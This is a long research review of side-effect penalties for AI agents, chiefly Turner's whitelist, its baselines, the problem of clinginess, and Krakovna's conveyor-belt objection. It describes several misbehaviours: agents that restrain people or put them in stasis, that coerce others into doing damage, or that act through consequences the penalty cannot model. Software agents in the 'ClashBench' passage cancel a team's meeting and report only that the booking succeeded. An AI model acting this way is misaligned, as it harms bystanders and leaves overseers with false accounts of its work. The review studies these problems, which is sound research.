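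Turner was optimistic at first. He thought that changing the object scheme should not change the agent's scores for the same worlds, then found that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written about this at length. The rule doesn't specify how to keep the scores the same. The agent needs a way to translate old objects into new ones, and Turner expected that even with the right translation, it would be difficult to prove that the whitelist would give the same results.

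In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) made progress on the translation by proving that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts are a function of another's. The result still holds when a model meets the conditions only approximately, but the two agents must make the same predictions about what they observe. An agent often adopts a new object scheme because it predicts better than the old one, and then the theorem does not apply directly.

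In September 2018, three months after proposing the whitelist, Turner listed requirements for impact measures. One was that the same actions with the same effects should get roughly the same impact score, however the agent represents the world. His example of a measure that fails this requirement was change in object identities, which is the basis of his whitelist penalty.

Turner no longer endorses that way of grading impact measures, but he did not go back to measuring impact by object identities. In 2019 he argued that impact does not mainly depend on how the world's state changes. He gave himself three minutes to list cases where a measure based on object identities would go wrong, and his list included losing one's keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical college test and going blind. All of these matter a great deal to somebody, though the objects involved may still be the same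 kinds of object afterwards.

A whitelist cannot fully meet the requirement, because its penalties depend on the object scheme. The practical question is whether a designer can get a good enough scheme and keep it stable.

### Can current models supply the object scheme?

*STATUS Bench* (2025), which tested eight vision-language models (systems that process images and text together), describes such models as good at recognising objects but still weak at recognising their states, which can differ subtly and by degrees. A robot using a whitelist has to recognise both, for example that the object on the floor is a vase and whether it is cracked.

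Breakage complicates the basic penalty, which follows one object at a time, because one vase becomes many shards. *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (Lam, Sun and Hariharan, 2026) describes a system for tracking objects that split or join. It tracks everything in a video forwards and backwards, since two objects joining look like one object splitting in reverse. The paper's benchmark contains 97 videos with 302 such changes. The system recovered 36.1% of them completely, with the right time, objects and description, and 48.2% of the changes it reported were completely correct. A penalty that relied on complete reports would miss almost two thirds of the changes.

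A whitelist may not need complete reports, though, because an agent can look up "vase to shards" if it knows that a vase broke, even without knowing which pixels the vase occupied. Lam and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, which was better at identifying what changed and when. It placed 65.2% of the changes at the right time and named the action correctly in 90.4% of those, or about 59% of all changes. It was poor at locating the objects, so even with the better of two object-finding programs it completely recovered only 11.3% of changes. Without the location, an agent can penalise the breaking of a vase but may struggle to tell whether its own arm knocked the vase over. About a fifth of the changes that GPT-4.1 reported also matched no real change at that time, and each could produce a false penalty.

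The weak point seems to be perception rather than reasoning. In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 1,500 questions that nobody can answer from a single frame, such as how many pages a person turned. People scored 90.5%, and the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4%. When the researchers replaced the video with a written account of each event on a few simple simulated tasks, leading models answered perfectly. More than half of Gemini's mistakes came from misreading an event, such as naming the wrong pair of cups in a swap. An agent could therefore apply the whitelist correctly and still penalise the wrong changes.

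The instructions a model receives can also affect what it reports. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that omit safety hazards unrelated to their task, even though they can otherwise report them. It compares them to people counting basketball passes in a video, about half of whom miss a person in a gorilla suit. Side effects are outside the task by definition, so a robot that uses one model both to plan its work and to list nearby objects may miss the changes that the penalty should cover. Turner's idea of pairing the agent with separate detection and tracking software could avoid this problem, because the designer need not tell that software what the task is.

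## How does the agent tell its own effects from everyone else's?

The basic whitelist penalty does not depend on who caused a change. If a child drops a glass while the robot is in the kitchen, the robot observes "glass to shards" and loses as much reward as if it had dropped the glass itself. It therefore gains by preventing anyone from dropping glasses. Turner calls an agent clingy when it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them. Krakovna and colleagues call the same behaviour interference.

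### From locked cupboards to stasis

Suppose a family breaks one glass a week and $\beta$ is 3. Over a year, the robot loses 156 points for breakages it didn't cause. Locking the glasses away might take time worth 10 points, but it incurs no penalty because a glass in a locked cupboard is still a glass. Raising $\beta$ to protect the vases gives the robot an even stronger incentive to lock the glasses away.

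In the extreme case that Turner describes, the easiest way for the agent to avoid penalties is to put every relevant object, which may include people, into some kind of protected stasis and pursue its goal around them. Suppose an agent can cure cancer, and "sick person to healthy person" is on its whitelist. The patients it saves will later break things, so a clingy agent would probably cure them and then put them in stasis.

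Turner thought this might not be a problem if the agent's reward function was nearly right and the designer scaled the penalty properly. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments and called clinginess the method's most damning fault. He argued that adding a safeguard to an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals already match its users' goals, should not make it misaligned. The whitelist fails this test, because a robot that served the family perfectly would start locking cupboards once somebody added the penalty.

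Turner replied that he now saw clinginess as the central issue, though he had not seen this when he began, and he defended publishing imperfect results as he worked. He attributed the problem to a mistaken assumption. He thought whitelisting comes close to what people want when an agent acts alone, however capable it is. But when there are other people whose autonomy matters, restricting them is also a side effect, and the penalty does not count it.

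### Three baselines

To stop charging the agent for other people's changes, the designer can compare the world with a suitable baseline. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three choices:

- The starting state, $s_0$, is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be at step $t$ if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be at step $t$ if the agent had acted as it did up to step $t-1$ and then done nothing for the last step.

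Imagine a robot carrying a box through a room where a woman has an apple and a vase of flowers. At step 1 the robot breaks the vase. At step 2 the woman eats the apple, as she had always intended. At step 3 she throws the flowers away because she has nothing to put them in. The robot does nothing but carry its box during steps 2 and 3. These objects differ from each baseline:

| Baseline | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
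|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | vase | vase, apple | vase, apple, flowers |
| Inaction since the start | vase | vase | vase, flowers |
| Inaction for the last step | vase | none | none |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalised when the woman eats the apple, so it has an incentive to keep the apple from her. Krakovna and colleagues observed this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. The inaction baseline removes the penalty for the apple, since she would have eaten it anyway, but the robot is still penalised for the flowers, which she threw away only because of what it had done. The robot is also penalised for the vase at every step, which can lead to offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalised for the vase once, when it breaks the vase, and never for the flowers.

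"Doing nothing" is hard to define. It could mean that nobody ever switched the agent on, or that the agent takes the no-op at every step. Turner noted that if an expensive new AI did nothing at all, its owners would probably decide that the design had failed and try another one. The agent would then be comparing its actions with a world run by a different AI. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where taking the no-op at any moment would cause a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it incurs no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. Following the road would be a better default, but they consider such defaults challenging to define without reference to the task.

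Chance makes the comparison even harder. In another of Krakovna's examples, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and should not break the vase itself the other nine times. To do both, it has to know what would have happened on this particular visit, rather than what happens on average.

### Turner's counterfactual rules

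Turner returned to clinginess in a follow-up post the same year. He asks when someone can say they did not start a forest fire. A person might light it, persuade somebody else to light it, unintentionally provoke them into lighting it, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. Turner suspects that, taken literally, the person is equally responsible in each case, since the fire happens if they act and not otherwise. An agent that could foresee all the results of its actions would then be responsible for all of them, and it would take precautions against everyone else.

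Turner proposes treating people as players who make choices, rather than as objects that the agent's actions push around. He calls the human $H$ and the machine $M$, and lets $H$ stand for everyone else at once. Krakovna suggested letting $H$ stand for the whole environment, because things other than people can also react to an agent. Turner assumes that the agent can identify every other decision-maker, which he admits seems hard, and can predict perfectly what they would do and what each action would cause.

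The agent's plan is $\pi_M$, and the human's behaviour is $\pi_H$. Under $\pi_M^{:t}$, the agent follows its plan for $t$ steps and then does nothing. The set $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ contains all side effects, immediate or delayed, that occur when the human acts according to $\pi_H$ and the agent according to $\pi_M$. A backslash between two sets means the elements of the first that are not in the second.

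**One choice each.** Turner draws a control panel with two buttons, one that razes a city for a gain of 0.001 and one marked "Don't". The agent charges itself for whatever would not have happened if it had done nothing:

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) \setminus \text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M^{:0}).$$

This is the inaction baseline. With a single choice it isolates everything the agent causes, including what happens later.

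**Repeated choices with fixed options.** Now both sides act many times, but nothing they do changes what either can do later, or what those actions would cause. People can still change their minds. Suppose a robot starts vacuuming, and a man who is annoyed by the noise slams down his glass and breaks it. He would not have done so in a quiet room, so the one-choice rule charges the robot. Turner's remedy is to keep the robot idle in the comparison but let the man behave as though he had seen it carry out its plan, written $\pi_H|\pi_M$:

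$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) \setminus \text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\; \pi_M^{:0}).$$

The glass now breaks in both versions, so the robot pays nothing for it.

In the general case, choices are repeated and the available options change, so one action can make another possible. Suppose the robot pushes a vase to the left, and the man then decides to break it, which he could not have done without the push. In the comparison where the robot does not act, the man behaves as though it had pushed the vase, but he cannot break the vase because it has not moved. The broken vase therefore appears only in the version where the robot acts, and the robot is penalised for the man's decision.

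Turner's answer is to go through the plan one step at a time. For each step $t$, the agent compares following the plan up to $t$ with following it up to $t-1$, and collects the effects that appear only in the longer run. His first version charged for everything collected in this way. But suppose the robot pushes a vase off a table and then catches it:

| Steps followed before stopping | What happens | New effect compared with one step fewer |
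|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vase stays on the table | |
| 1 (push) | The vase falls and breaks | vase to shards |
| 2 (push, then catch) | The vase stays whole | none |

The comparison between one step and none yields a broken vase, so the robot pays for damage that never happens. Cutting the plan short creates an effect that a later part of the plan would have prevented. Turner therefore adds a condition, which is that the effect must also occur when the agent carries out the full plan. For a plan of $T$ steps, the agent pays for

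$$\left(\,\bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M^{:t}) \setminus \text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M^{:t-1})\Big]\right) \cap\; \text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M).$$

The large union sign combines the new effects from every step, and the $\cap$ keeps only those that really happen. A whitelisting agent then drops any on its list. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of people.

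An effect counts as the same in two simulations only if it is the same change to the same object at the same time step. Turner gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. An agent that causes similar destruction is still penalised, even though the asteroid was coming anyway, unless the agent's effects match those of the impact exactly.

In the case of the man and the vase, this rule penalises the robot for what the man does. The man breaks the vase if the robot pushes it and stops, but not if the robot never pushes it. The breakage also happens under the full plan, so it meets both conditions for a penalty. This conflicts with Turner's conclusion that the rule solves clinginess because it penalises the agent for its own effects and not for the human's.

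The robot would avoid the penalty if the comparison covered only step $t$, since the man hits the vase after the push. But the robot would then also avoid a penalty for pushing a vase off a table and letting it fall. Turner confirmed in the comments that both simulations should run indefinitely, and the catching example makes sense only if they do. The formula does not distinguish a vase that breaks because of gravity from one that breaks because a man hit it.

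Holding the man's behaviour fixed could give the result Turner wanted. In both simulations, he would do what he would have done if the agent had stopped at step $t-1$. He would leave the pushed vase alone, so the agent would not be penalised for his later decision. A vase pushed off the table would still fall and count against the agent. The designer therefore has to decide whether the simulated people may react to the agent's latest action.

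### Restraining people or acting through them

Turner found that the agent has a bad incentive whether or not it is penalised for people's reactions. If it is penalised for them, it has a reason to take away people's freedom to react, and in the extreme to put them in stasis. He adds that having no comparison at all, as in the original whitelist, makes this worse. If the agent isn't penalised for people's reactions, it can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage, for example by threatening them or coercing them more directly. Exempting people's reactions is therefore safe only if nobody can manipulate the people around the agent.

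A rule that penalised coercion but not ordinary influence would avoid both problems. Turner could not see how to write one without deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. He asks what separates an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from an agent that does something, after which the person decides for their own reasons to break it.

He ended up slightly more pessimistic, though he had not worked on the problem for long. One of his hunches was that a neat solution, if one exists, might use an equivalent of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result among the players according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined in. The pushed vase breaks only if the robot pushes and the man strikes, so whoever joins second completes the breakage, and each gets half the blame. At gunpoint, the breakage again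 takes both a threat and a blow, so the blame is again split in half, and the plain Shapley value does not capture the difference Turner was looking for.

Krakovna doubted the first half of the dilemma. She was not sure that penalising an agent for human reactions would lead it to put people in stasis, because stasis is itself a large effect. The penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence on people, which she thought would be good. She later added that, with a stepwise baseline, the agent gains nothing by suppressing people's reactions after it has acted, because those reactions are by then part of the baseline. Before it acts, it prefers whatever will lead people to change fewer things, which she considered desirable overall. Turner agreed that this would be a good property in the hands of a reasonable person, but he worried that an agent would constrain people's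 reactions in advance as much as it could.

Krakovna's argument works only if the impact measure counts stasis as a large effect. A whitelist may not, because a person in stasis is still a person. The designer could add "person in stasis" to the object scheme, but the agent could restrain people in many other ways. Locking a door, for example, doesn't turn the people or the door into another kind of thing. Turner said he didn't know how to make a measure count it as an effect when the agent stops humans from having effects, without strongly encouraging offsetting.

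### Counting what other people can no longer do

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues argue that whether a change is harmful often depends on the people it affects. They measure side effects by what other agents in the same environment can no longer do. A robot that keeps a screwdriver barely changes the world, but it prevents anyone else who needs the screwdriver from using it.

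They define two such losses. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal beforehand and cannot reach it afterwards. It has a policy side effect if the other agent can no longer reach the goal in the particular way it would have used, even if another way remains. Given a list of pairs, each consisting of a goal $g$ and an agent $i$ that might want it, the score for goals is

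$$\sum_{(g,i)} w(g,i) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ can no longer reach } g\,],$$

where $w$ is the weight of the goal and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

The main example is a robot truck on its way to a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and a better plan blocks only one goal. The raccoon then reaches the fountain, but by a different path than it would have taken, so the plan still has two policy side effects.

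To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues add steps to an ordinary planning problem. Once the truck has reached the factory, the planner must take each goal on the list and either find a way for the animal to reach it from the resulting state, which adds no penalty, or add the goal's weight to the total penalty. The complete solution with the lowest total starts with the truck plan that blocks the least, by weight.

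They compared this method with one that changes as few facts about the world as possible. In the truck problem, minimising change reduced the number of changed facts from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three goals. Across ten distinct problems, ordinary planning blocked 40 of the 52 plans that the other agents might have followed. Minimising change blocked 33, and planning to protect the other agents' plans blocked 11. The number of changes was therefore a poor guide to the harm done to others, which is a problem for a whitelist because it can only count changes. Finding a truck plan that protects the animals' goals also took longer, at 38 seconds instead of half a second.

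This definition penalises the agent for restraining others. Locking the cupboard blocks anyone who planned to drink from a glass, and a person in stasis can't carry out any plan at all. The definition also addresses Turner's complaint that "out of reach" depends on who is reaching. Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can put something on a high shelf and still use it, while shorter agents can't.

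But it does not stop an agent from using people to cause effects, because the other agents in this setting act only after the first one has finished, so the truck never has a chance to threaten the beaver. The designer also has to supply the list of goals and their weights, and Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent protecting the goals on the list could disrupt goals left off it.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied agents that act at the same time. They trained an assistant to help one user in a small gridworld that also contained a bystander, and measured how much control the bystander lost. They measured control as empowerment, the amount of information that the bystander's actions carry about the state a few steps later. A bystander that chooses evenly among four moves has 2 bits of empowerment if the moves lead to four different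 states, and zero if they all lead to the same state.

In one version the assistant could move boxes from anywhere and freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. When Yang and colleagues trained it to infer the user's goal and help with it, the bystander lost control in 96 of 100 randomly generated layouts, compared with 58 when the assistant could not freeze anyone. In the layout they examined closely, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. They suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. When they trained it to increase the user's empowerment instead, the bystander lost control in 27 layouts. The training included no impact penalty, so an agent can have a reason to restrain people without one.

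These figures depend on the baseline, and Yang and colleagues compared the trained assistant with one that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. They count this as a loss of control because an assistant acting at random sometimes moves the box. If they had compared it with an assistant that does nothing, they would have counted no loss.

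Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to increase the empowerment of the user and the bystander equally. The new objective increased the bystander's control in 52% of the 106 layouts where the earlier assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer to whose control should count for more.

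Software agents already disrupt other people's plans in ordinary work. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models tasks that needed something another task was already using, such as memory, disk space or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the other task failed. One agent, asked to book a room for eight, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get it and reported only that the booking had succeeded.

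An automated audit found that these agents deliberately interfered with the other task in 57.1% of runs. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand, and the audit was right in 98% of them. Better prediction of side effects would not have stopped an agent that had already identified the conflict, but a penalty for blocking other people's plans would at least give it a reason to look for another way. Telling the agents not to affect existing tasks reduced the interference but did not eliminate it.

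## When is putting a vase on a conveyor belt a side effect?

The stepwise baseline, which isolates what the agent's latest action changed, keeps a robot from being penalised for other people's changes. But it also exempts damage the robot itself causes if that damage takes more than one step to occur. Krakovna pointed this out in a 2018 comment on Turner's post about clinginess, using the example of a vase on a conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues use the same example in their paper to illustrate delayed effects, which are changes that happen some steps after the action that caused them.

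### Four steps on the belt

Suppose the robot lifts a vase from the floor onto a moving belt at step 1 and then stands still. The belt carries the vase during steps 2 and 3 and drops it into a crusher at step 4.

| Step | What happens | What would happen if the robot skipped its action at this step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot puts the vase on the belt | The vase stays near the belt | vase on belt |
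| 2 | The belt carries the vase | The belt carries the vase | none |
| 3 | The belt carries the vase | The belt carries the vase | none |
| 4 | The crusher breaks the vase | The crusher breaks the vase | none |

By step 4, both versions of events include what the robot did at step 1. The vase breaks in both, so the robot is not penalised for the breakage. The penalty can apply only at step 1, to the transition from "vase near belt" to "vase on belt". If that transition is on the whitelist, the robot can destroy the vase without any penalty.

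Even penalising step 1, putting the vase on the belt, requires an addition to Turner's object scheme, because a vase on a belt is still classed as a vase. Krakovna's example assumes that the designer has already added object classes that record where a vase is.

Turner's original penalty does register the breakage at step 4, and so does a comparison with inaction since the start, because the vase would otherwise still be on the floor. But both also penalise the robot for some of what other people do. This is clinginess, and fixing it introduces the belt problem.

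### One transition, three belts

Leaving "vase near belt to vase on belt" off the whitelist would penalise the agent for putting a vase on the belt. Krakovna objects that this makes no sense in a vase factory, where the agent's job is to put vases on the belt so that they reach the next step of manufacture.

A whitelist assigns each transition a verdict, $w(a,b)$, which depends only on the kind $a$ before the change and the kind $b$ after it. Her two cases, the crusher belt and the factory belt, have the same $a$ and $b$, so they get the same verdict. But the right verdict differs, so the whitelist is wrong about one of them whichever verdict the designer chooses. More accurate detection would not help, because the robot has classified both vases correctly. More demonstrations would not help either, as long as the agent stores what it learns from them as pairs of kinds.

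The case is harder if a woman stands at the end of a third belt to lift the vases off, and any vase she misses falls into a crusher.

| Where the belt leads | The vase after step 4 | If the transition is on the list | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crusher | Shards | The robot breaks vases for free | The robot rightly pays |
| The next production stage | A glazed vase | The robot rightly works for free | The robot pays for doing its job |
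| A person who lifts vases off | Usually a whole vase | The robot ignores a small risk | The robot pays as if every vase broke |

If someone catches 19 out of 20 vases before they break, a fair penalty for putting one on the belt is the expected damage, 0.05 vases. The whitelist can only assign a penalty of 0 or 1. When that person leaves for lunch, the fair penalty rises to 1, even though the robot, the vase and the belt haven't changed.

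One might reply that a penalty does not forbid an action. Krakovna herself noted, about a related proposal, that a designer can trade this kind of penalty off against the task reward, so that the agent still takes actions that are useful enough. Suppose the factory robot earns 10 points for each vase it puts on the belt and $\beta$ is 3. It loses 3 points per vase to the penalty but keeps working, while a household robot that gains nothing from using a belt avoids it.

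This works when the useful action earns much more than the harmful one, as with the omelette and the vase, but fails when they earn the same. The factory robot earns 10 points for sending a vase to be glazed. Suppose another robot earns 10 points for each item it clears off a bench, and it clears a vase by sending it to the crusher. At $\beta = 3$ both robots use the belt, and at $\beta = 11$ neither does.

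### Finer kinds of object

The designer could split "vase on belt" into "vase on belt to crusher" and "vase on belt to glazing". The whitelist can then allow one transition without the other.

But the new kinds are partly predictions. A vase looks the same on camera whether the belt leads to glazing or to the crusher, so the detector can't tell the kinds apart without information about where the belt goes. Suppose a lever switches the belt from glazing to the crusher. If the robot pulls the lever while a vase is on its way, the vase should change kind at that moment, though nothing has touched it. To register the change, the robot needs a causal model, which describes what would happen under each possible action.

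Turner's latent space has the same problem. If the agent learned the space from pictures, a vase on a crusher belt and a vase on a glazing belt occupy the same point, so when the demonstrations include one, the dissimilarity score for the other is zero. The agent could instead learn a space that places objects with similar futures near each other, but it would then have to learn to predict those futures.

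It would also have to learn them as effects of its own actions. Suppose factory workers put mostly cracked vases on belt B, which leads to an inspection bench where staff smash the cracked ones and keep the rest. If 90 of every 100 vases on the belt end up as shards, an agent that relies on correlations will conclude that the belt breaks vases, even though a sound vase would come to no harm there. The agent needs to know what would happen to *this* vase if the robot put it on the belt, and it would get that wrong for a sound vase if it used the overall breakage rate.

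### Entries that depend on the task

Alternatively, the designer could keep the kinds simple and attach a condition to each entry, such as "vase near belt to vase on belt, when working in the vase factory". This handles Krakovna's two cases and might be enough for a robot that does one job in one building.

But a factory can contain both kinds of belt. It may crush its misshapen vases to reuse the clay, so the robot should put those on the crusher belt and the good ones on the other. The condition then has to include the belt's destination, the state of the vase, whether the belt is running, whether somebody is waiting at the end, and so on.

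The number of cases grows quickly. An object scheme with 50 kinds has 2,450 directed pairs. Ten yes-or-no features of the situation can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, which gives

$$2{,}450 \times 1{,}024 = 2{,}508{,}800$$

possible verdicts. The designer does not have to think about all of these, since the agent still pays for anything unlisted. But a modest list of ten permitted transitions already involves 10,240 combinations, and in each one somebody has to decide whether the change is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about defining disruptions through predefined features of the state. They accept that such approaches can be sufficient in a narrow set of environments, but say that they often require a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to more complex and diverse ones.

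In practice, most features make no difference to most changes. Slicing a carrot has the same result whichever way the belt runs. If only two of the ten features affect what happens to a vase on a belt, that entry has four cases instead of 1,024, and a person could decide them in a minute. But to discard the other eight features, the designer must already know which ones affect what happens to the vase, and the list was supposed to make that causal knowledge unnecessary.

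### Tracing the shards back

The designer could also leave the belt off the list and delay any penalty until a vase breaks. The robot would then check whether one of its own earlier actions was responsible and, if so, receive the penalty for "vase to shards". In the factory nothing breaks, so there is no penalty. At the crusher, the robot is penalised at step 4 for what it did at step 1. An agent that learns from delayed rewards can connect the penalty to the earlier action and will eventually stop using the crusher belt.

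This is the most attractive of the repairs because the whitelist can go back to changes that people recognise as good or bad. But checking who was responsible means asking whether the vase would have broken if the robot had left it on the floor, which a record of what actually happened can't show. Suppose the belt was still when the robot put the vase down, and a worker switched it on at step 2. The vase would have survived if either of them had not acted. Whether the robot should be penalised then depends on whether it could have expected the worker to switch on the belt.

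The robot also has to find out about the breakage. If the crusher is in another building, the robot never observes the shards, so a penalty based on its observations won't include them. If the robot also has no model that predicts the breakage, it learns that the belt is dangerous only after some vases have been broken.

### A missing condition is not like a missing entry

Turner's claim that an incomplete whitelist is safe holds when entries are missing, as long as the penalty is high enough. But a whitelist can also be incomplete because an entry lacks a condition. For example, if an entry allows a vase near a conveyor belt to be put on it, but omits the condition that the belt must not lead to a crusher, the whitelist permits more than the designer intended.

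A missing condition on a whitelist entry is hard to notice because it causes no trouble until, for example, the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt that leads to a crusher. An owner discovers a missing entry sooner, because the robot leaves a job undone. So the safety claim holds only if every entry is harmless in every situation the agent will encounter.

Demonstrations from one workplace cannot establish that putting a vase on a conveyor belt is safe in another. Suppose the agent watches 1,000 videos of workers in one factory putting vases on belts, and no vase breaks. If the videos are a fair sample, the breakage rate in that factory is probably below 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule. But the videos contain no information about the recycling plant across the road, where none of them were shot.

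The videos also don't show which features of the factory made the action safe. In every video the belt led to the glazing room, the floor was concrete and the workers wore gloves. An agent could only learn that the destination matters by seeing a belt that leads somewhere else, and people filming acceptable behaviour will leave out clips of vases going into a crusher. A worker may also make the action safe by what she does next. If she puts a vase on the belt and then walks to the other end to lift it off, an agent that records pairs of kinds will learn that it may put vases on belts, but not that it has to lift them off at the other end.

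A cautious designer could treat the list as valid only in the workplace where the agent learned it. The agent would then start with an empty list in every new building, which is safe but means building the list again each time. Even then, the factory may reroute a belt, and an entry that was harmless for years will start to result in broken vases.

### Turner's reply

Turner accepted that Krakovna's objection was correct for his post as written, which had left out that both simulations in his counterfactual rule keep running indefinitely. At step 1, the robot therefore compares a future in which it puts the vase on the belt with one in which it doesn't. At the crusher, the shards appear only in the future where the robot acts, so the rule penalises the robot for them once. In the factory, the same comparison yields a glazed vase, so the whitelist can include "vase to glazed vase" and needs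 no entry that mentions belts.

This answers the timing part of the objection if the simulator is always right. The method still depends on knowing where each belt leads, but the simulator must now supply that information instead of the list. Krakovna had said that the method needed "accurate task-specific causal information", and considered this a big ask. Turner agreed that modelling remote consequences in this way was a big ask, but said he had aimed to find a solution that ignored practical limits and see where that left them.

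Even a perfect simulator would not settle every case. In the factory that reuses its clay, "vase to shards" is a side effect for good vases and the purpose of the task for misshapen ones. The whitelist can misclassify one of these outcomes even if the robot predicts both exactly, so someone has to tell the robot which vases the factory wants to keep.

### Acting through what nobody can predict

Krakovna also thought the agent would have an incentive to exploit this gap. Some consequences are butterfly effects, which start from a small change and are too intricate to model. An agent penalised only for modelled consequences does better by acting through unmodelled ones, so she expected it to channel its impact through the butterfly effects of whitelisted transitions.

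Suppose a robot earns points for free shelf space, and its whitelist includes "closed window to open window". On a windy day it opens the window, and several steps later the draught blows a vase off the shelf. If the penalty covers only the delayed effects that the causal model predicts, and the model leaves out draughts, the robot earns points for the cleared space and receives no penalty for the vase.

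An agent could exploit consequences that are hard to predict, because the part of it that makes plans may predict them better than the model behind the penalty does. An agent that learns by trial and error, like the one in Turner's test, doesn't need to predict them at all. It only has to find that opening the window tends to bring more reward. If a consequence is so chaotic that every action makes it equally likely, the agent can't aim for it and the incentive disappears, though the consequence may still do harm.

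Turner also worried that an intelligent agent would probably pursue its goal as hard as ever while avoiding penalties, either through the allowed transitions or through technicalities of object recognition. He suspected that an ideal solution would have far fewer adjustable parts than a whitelist, and perhaps none. Adding conditions to every entry would increase the number of adjustable parts.

### Doing without the list

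In the same discussion, Turner considered replacing the whitelist with a penalty for any difference between the transitions at each time step and those that would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This would remove the risk of forgetting a condition, since there would be no whitelist entries. But Turner saw that it basically locks the agent into one history of the world. Krakovna gave the example of an agent that deflects an asteroid. People go on to do countless things that they would not have done otherwise, and all of them count as differences. The agent then has an incentive to offset, that is, to undo the good it has done.

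The question of how much information an impact measure needs about the meaning of changes came up again two years later, in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), which Krakovna posted under the name Vika. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argued that the measure needs semantic structure, that is, information about what kind of change has occurred. He compared a living pedestrian becoming a dead one, which is bad, with a pigeon on the road becoming a pigeon in flight, which is fine.

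Krakovna replied that a measure could distinguish these without any list, because hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon. Such a measure might also distinguish the crusher from the glazing room if it accounts for effects far enough in the future, since people can do more with a glazed vase than with shards. She wanted as little semantic structure as possible but agreed that impact measures were unlikely to work without any. She thought agents could plausibly learn the structure they need by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner thought explicit structure would be necessary when the answer depends on what people value, as in a choice between running over cats and running over pigeons. He thought it would also be necessary when the damage is too remote to affect the agent's own options, as with broken vases on the other side of the planet.

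### Effects that follow from reaching the goal

Without a rule that recognises wanted consequences, the designer has to list them, and the list soon becomes unmanageable. Krakovna noted that an agent that cures cancer would need a whitelist covering all the important long-term results of a cure, such as longer life expectancy, and thought it would be hard to capture them all.

Taylor and colleagues, from whom Turner took the example of the homeless family, suggest such a rule. They call an effect a "follow-on effect" if achieving the goal causes it. Once the house exists, the family can live in it, so the improvement in their lives is a follow-on effect. Demolishing the neighbours' houses for materials is not one, because the completed house didn't cause it. They expect people to want most follow-on effects and not to want most others, though they say the match isn't perfect. They hope an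 agent could use its causal model to choose a plan with the follow-on effects and few others.

They propose separating the two with the causal counterfactuals of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. In Pearl's notation, $do(X = x)$ means setting a variable $X$ to the value $x$ from outside, without changing whatever normally determines it. Let $G$ be 1 if the agent achieves its goal and 0 if it doesn't. One way to make the idea exact is to count an effect as follow-on if it differs between $do(G = 1)$ and $do(G = 0)$ while everything that does not depend on $G$ stays the same. For example, if a house simply appeared on the plot, the family would move in and the neighbours' houses would still be standing, so only the family's move counts as follow-on.

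The answer this test gives for the belt depends on how the designer words the goal. Suppose the task is to clear the bench. If the bench became clear by itself, with the vase in a cupboard, the vase would be whole, so the breakage is not a follow-on effect and the agent should avoid it. Now suppose the task is to put the vase on the belt. If the vase just appeared there, the crusher would still break it, so the breakage counts as a follow-on effect and the agent treats it as probably wanted. The second answer is right only if the person who gave the order knew about the crusher.

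The rule also has a gap in the factory belt example. When the goal is a finished vase, moving the vase to the glazing room is a means to that goal rather than a consequence of it, so the rule does not exempt the move. The designer would still need a whitelist for the means, including the transition from "near belt" to "on belt".

One of the paper's authors defended a version of the idea in the comments on Turner's first post. For a goal such as making money, the agent would list the other effects of its plan, score them, and check that they explained any further consequences. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write the scoring rule, which would have to allow inventing and selling useful gadgets but rule out hacking a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and selling gadgets that catch fire. The commenter thought such a rule would amount to a full statement of what the user values. The author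 accepted that the approach shifted most of the problem onto translating the agent's model of the world into human concepts.

### Objectives that leave out some causal paths

Later researchers developed Pearl's tools into a training method that relies on separating the routes by which one thing affects another. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains this with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects the students' test results directly, because they can watch the lecture again, and indirectly, because fewer of them attend.

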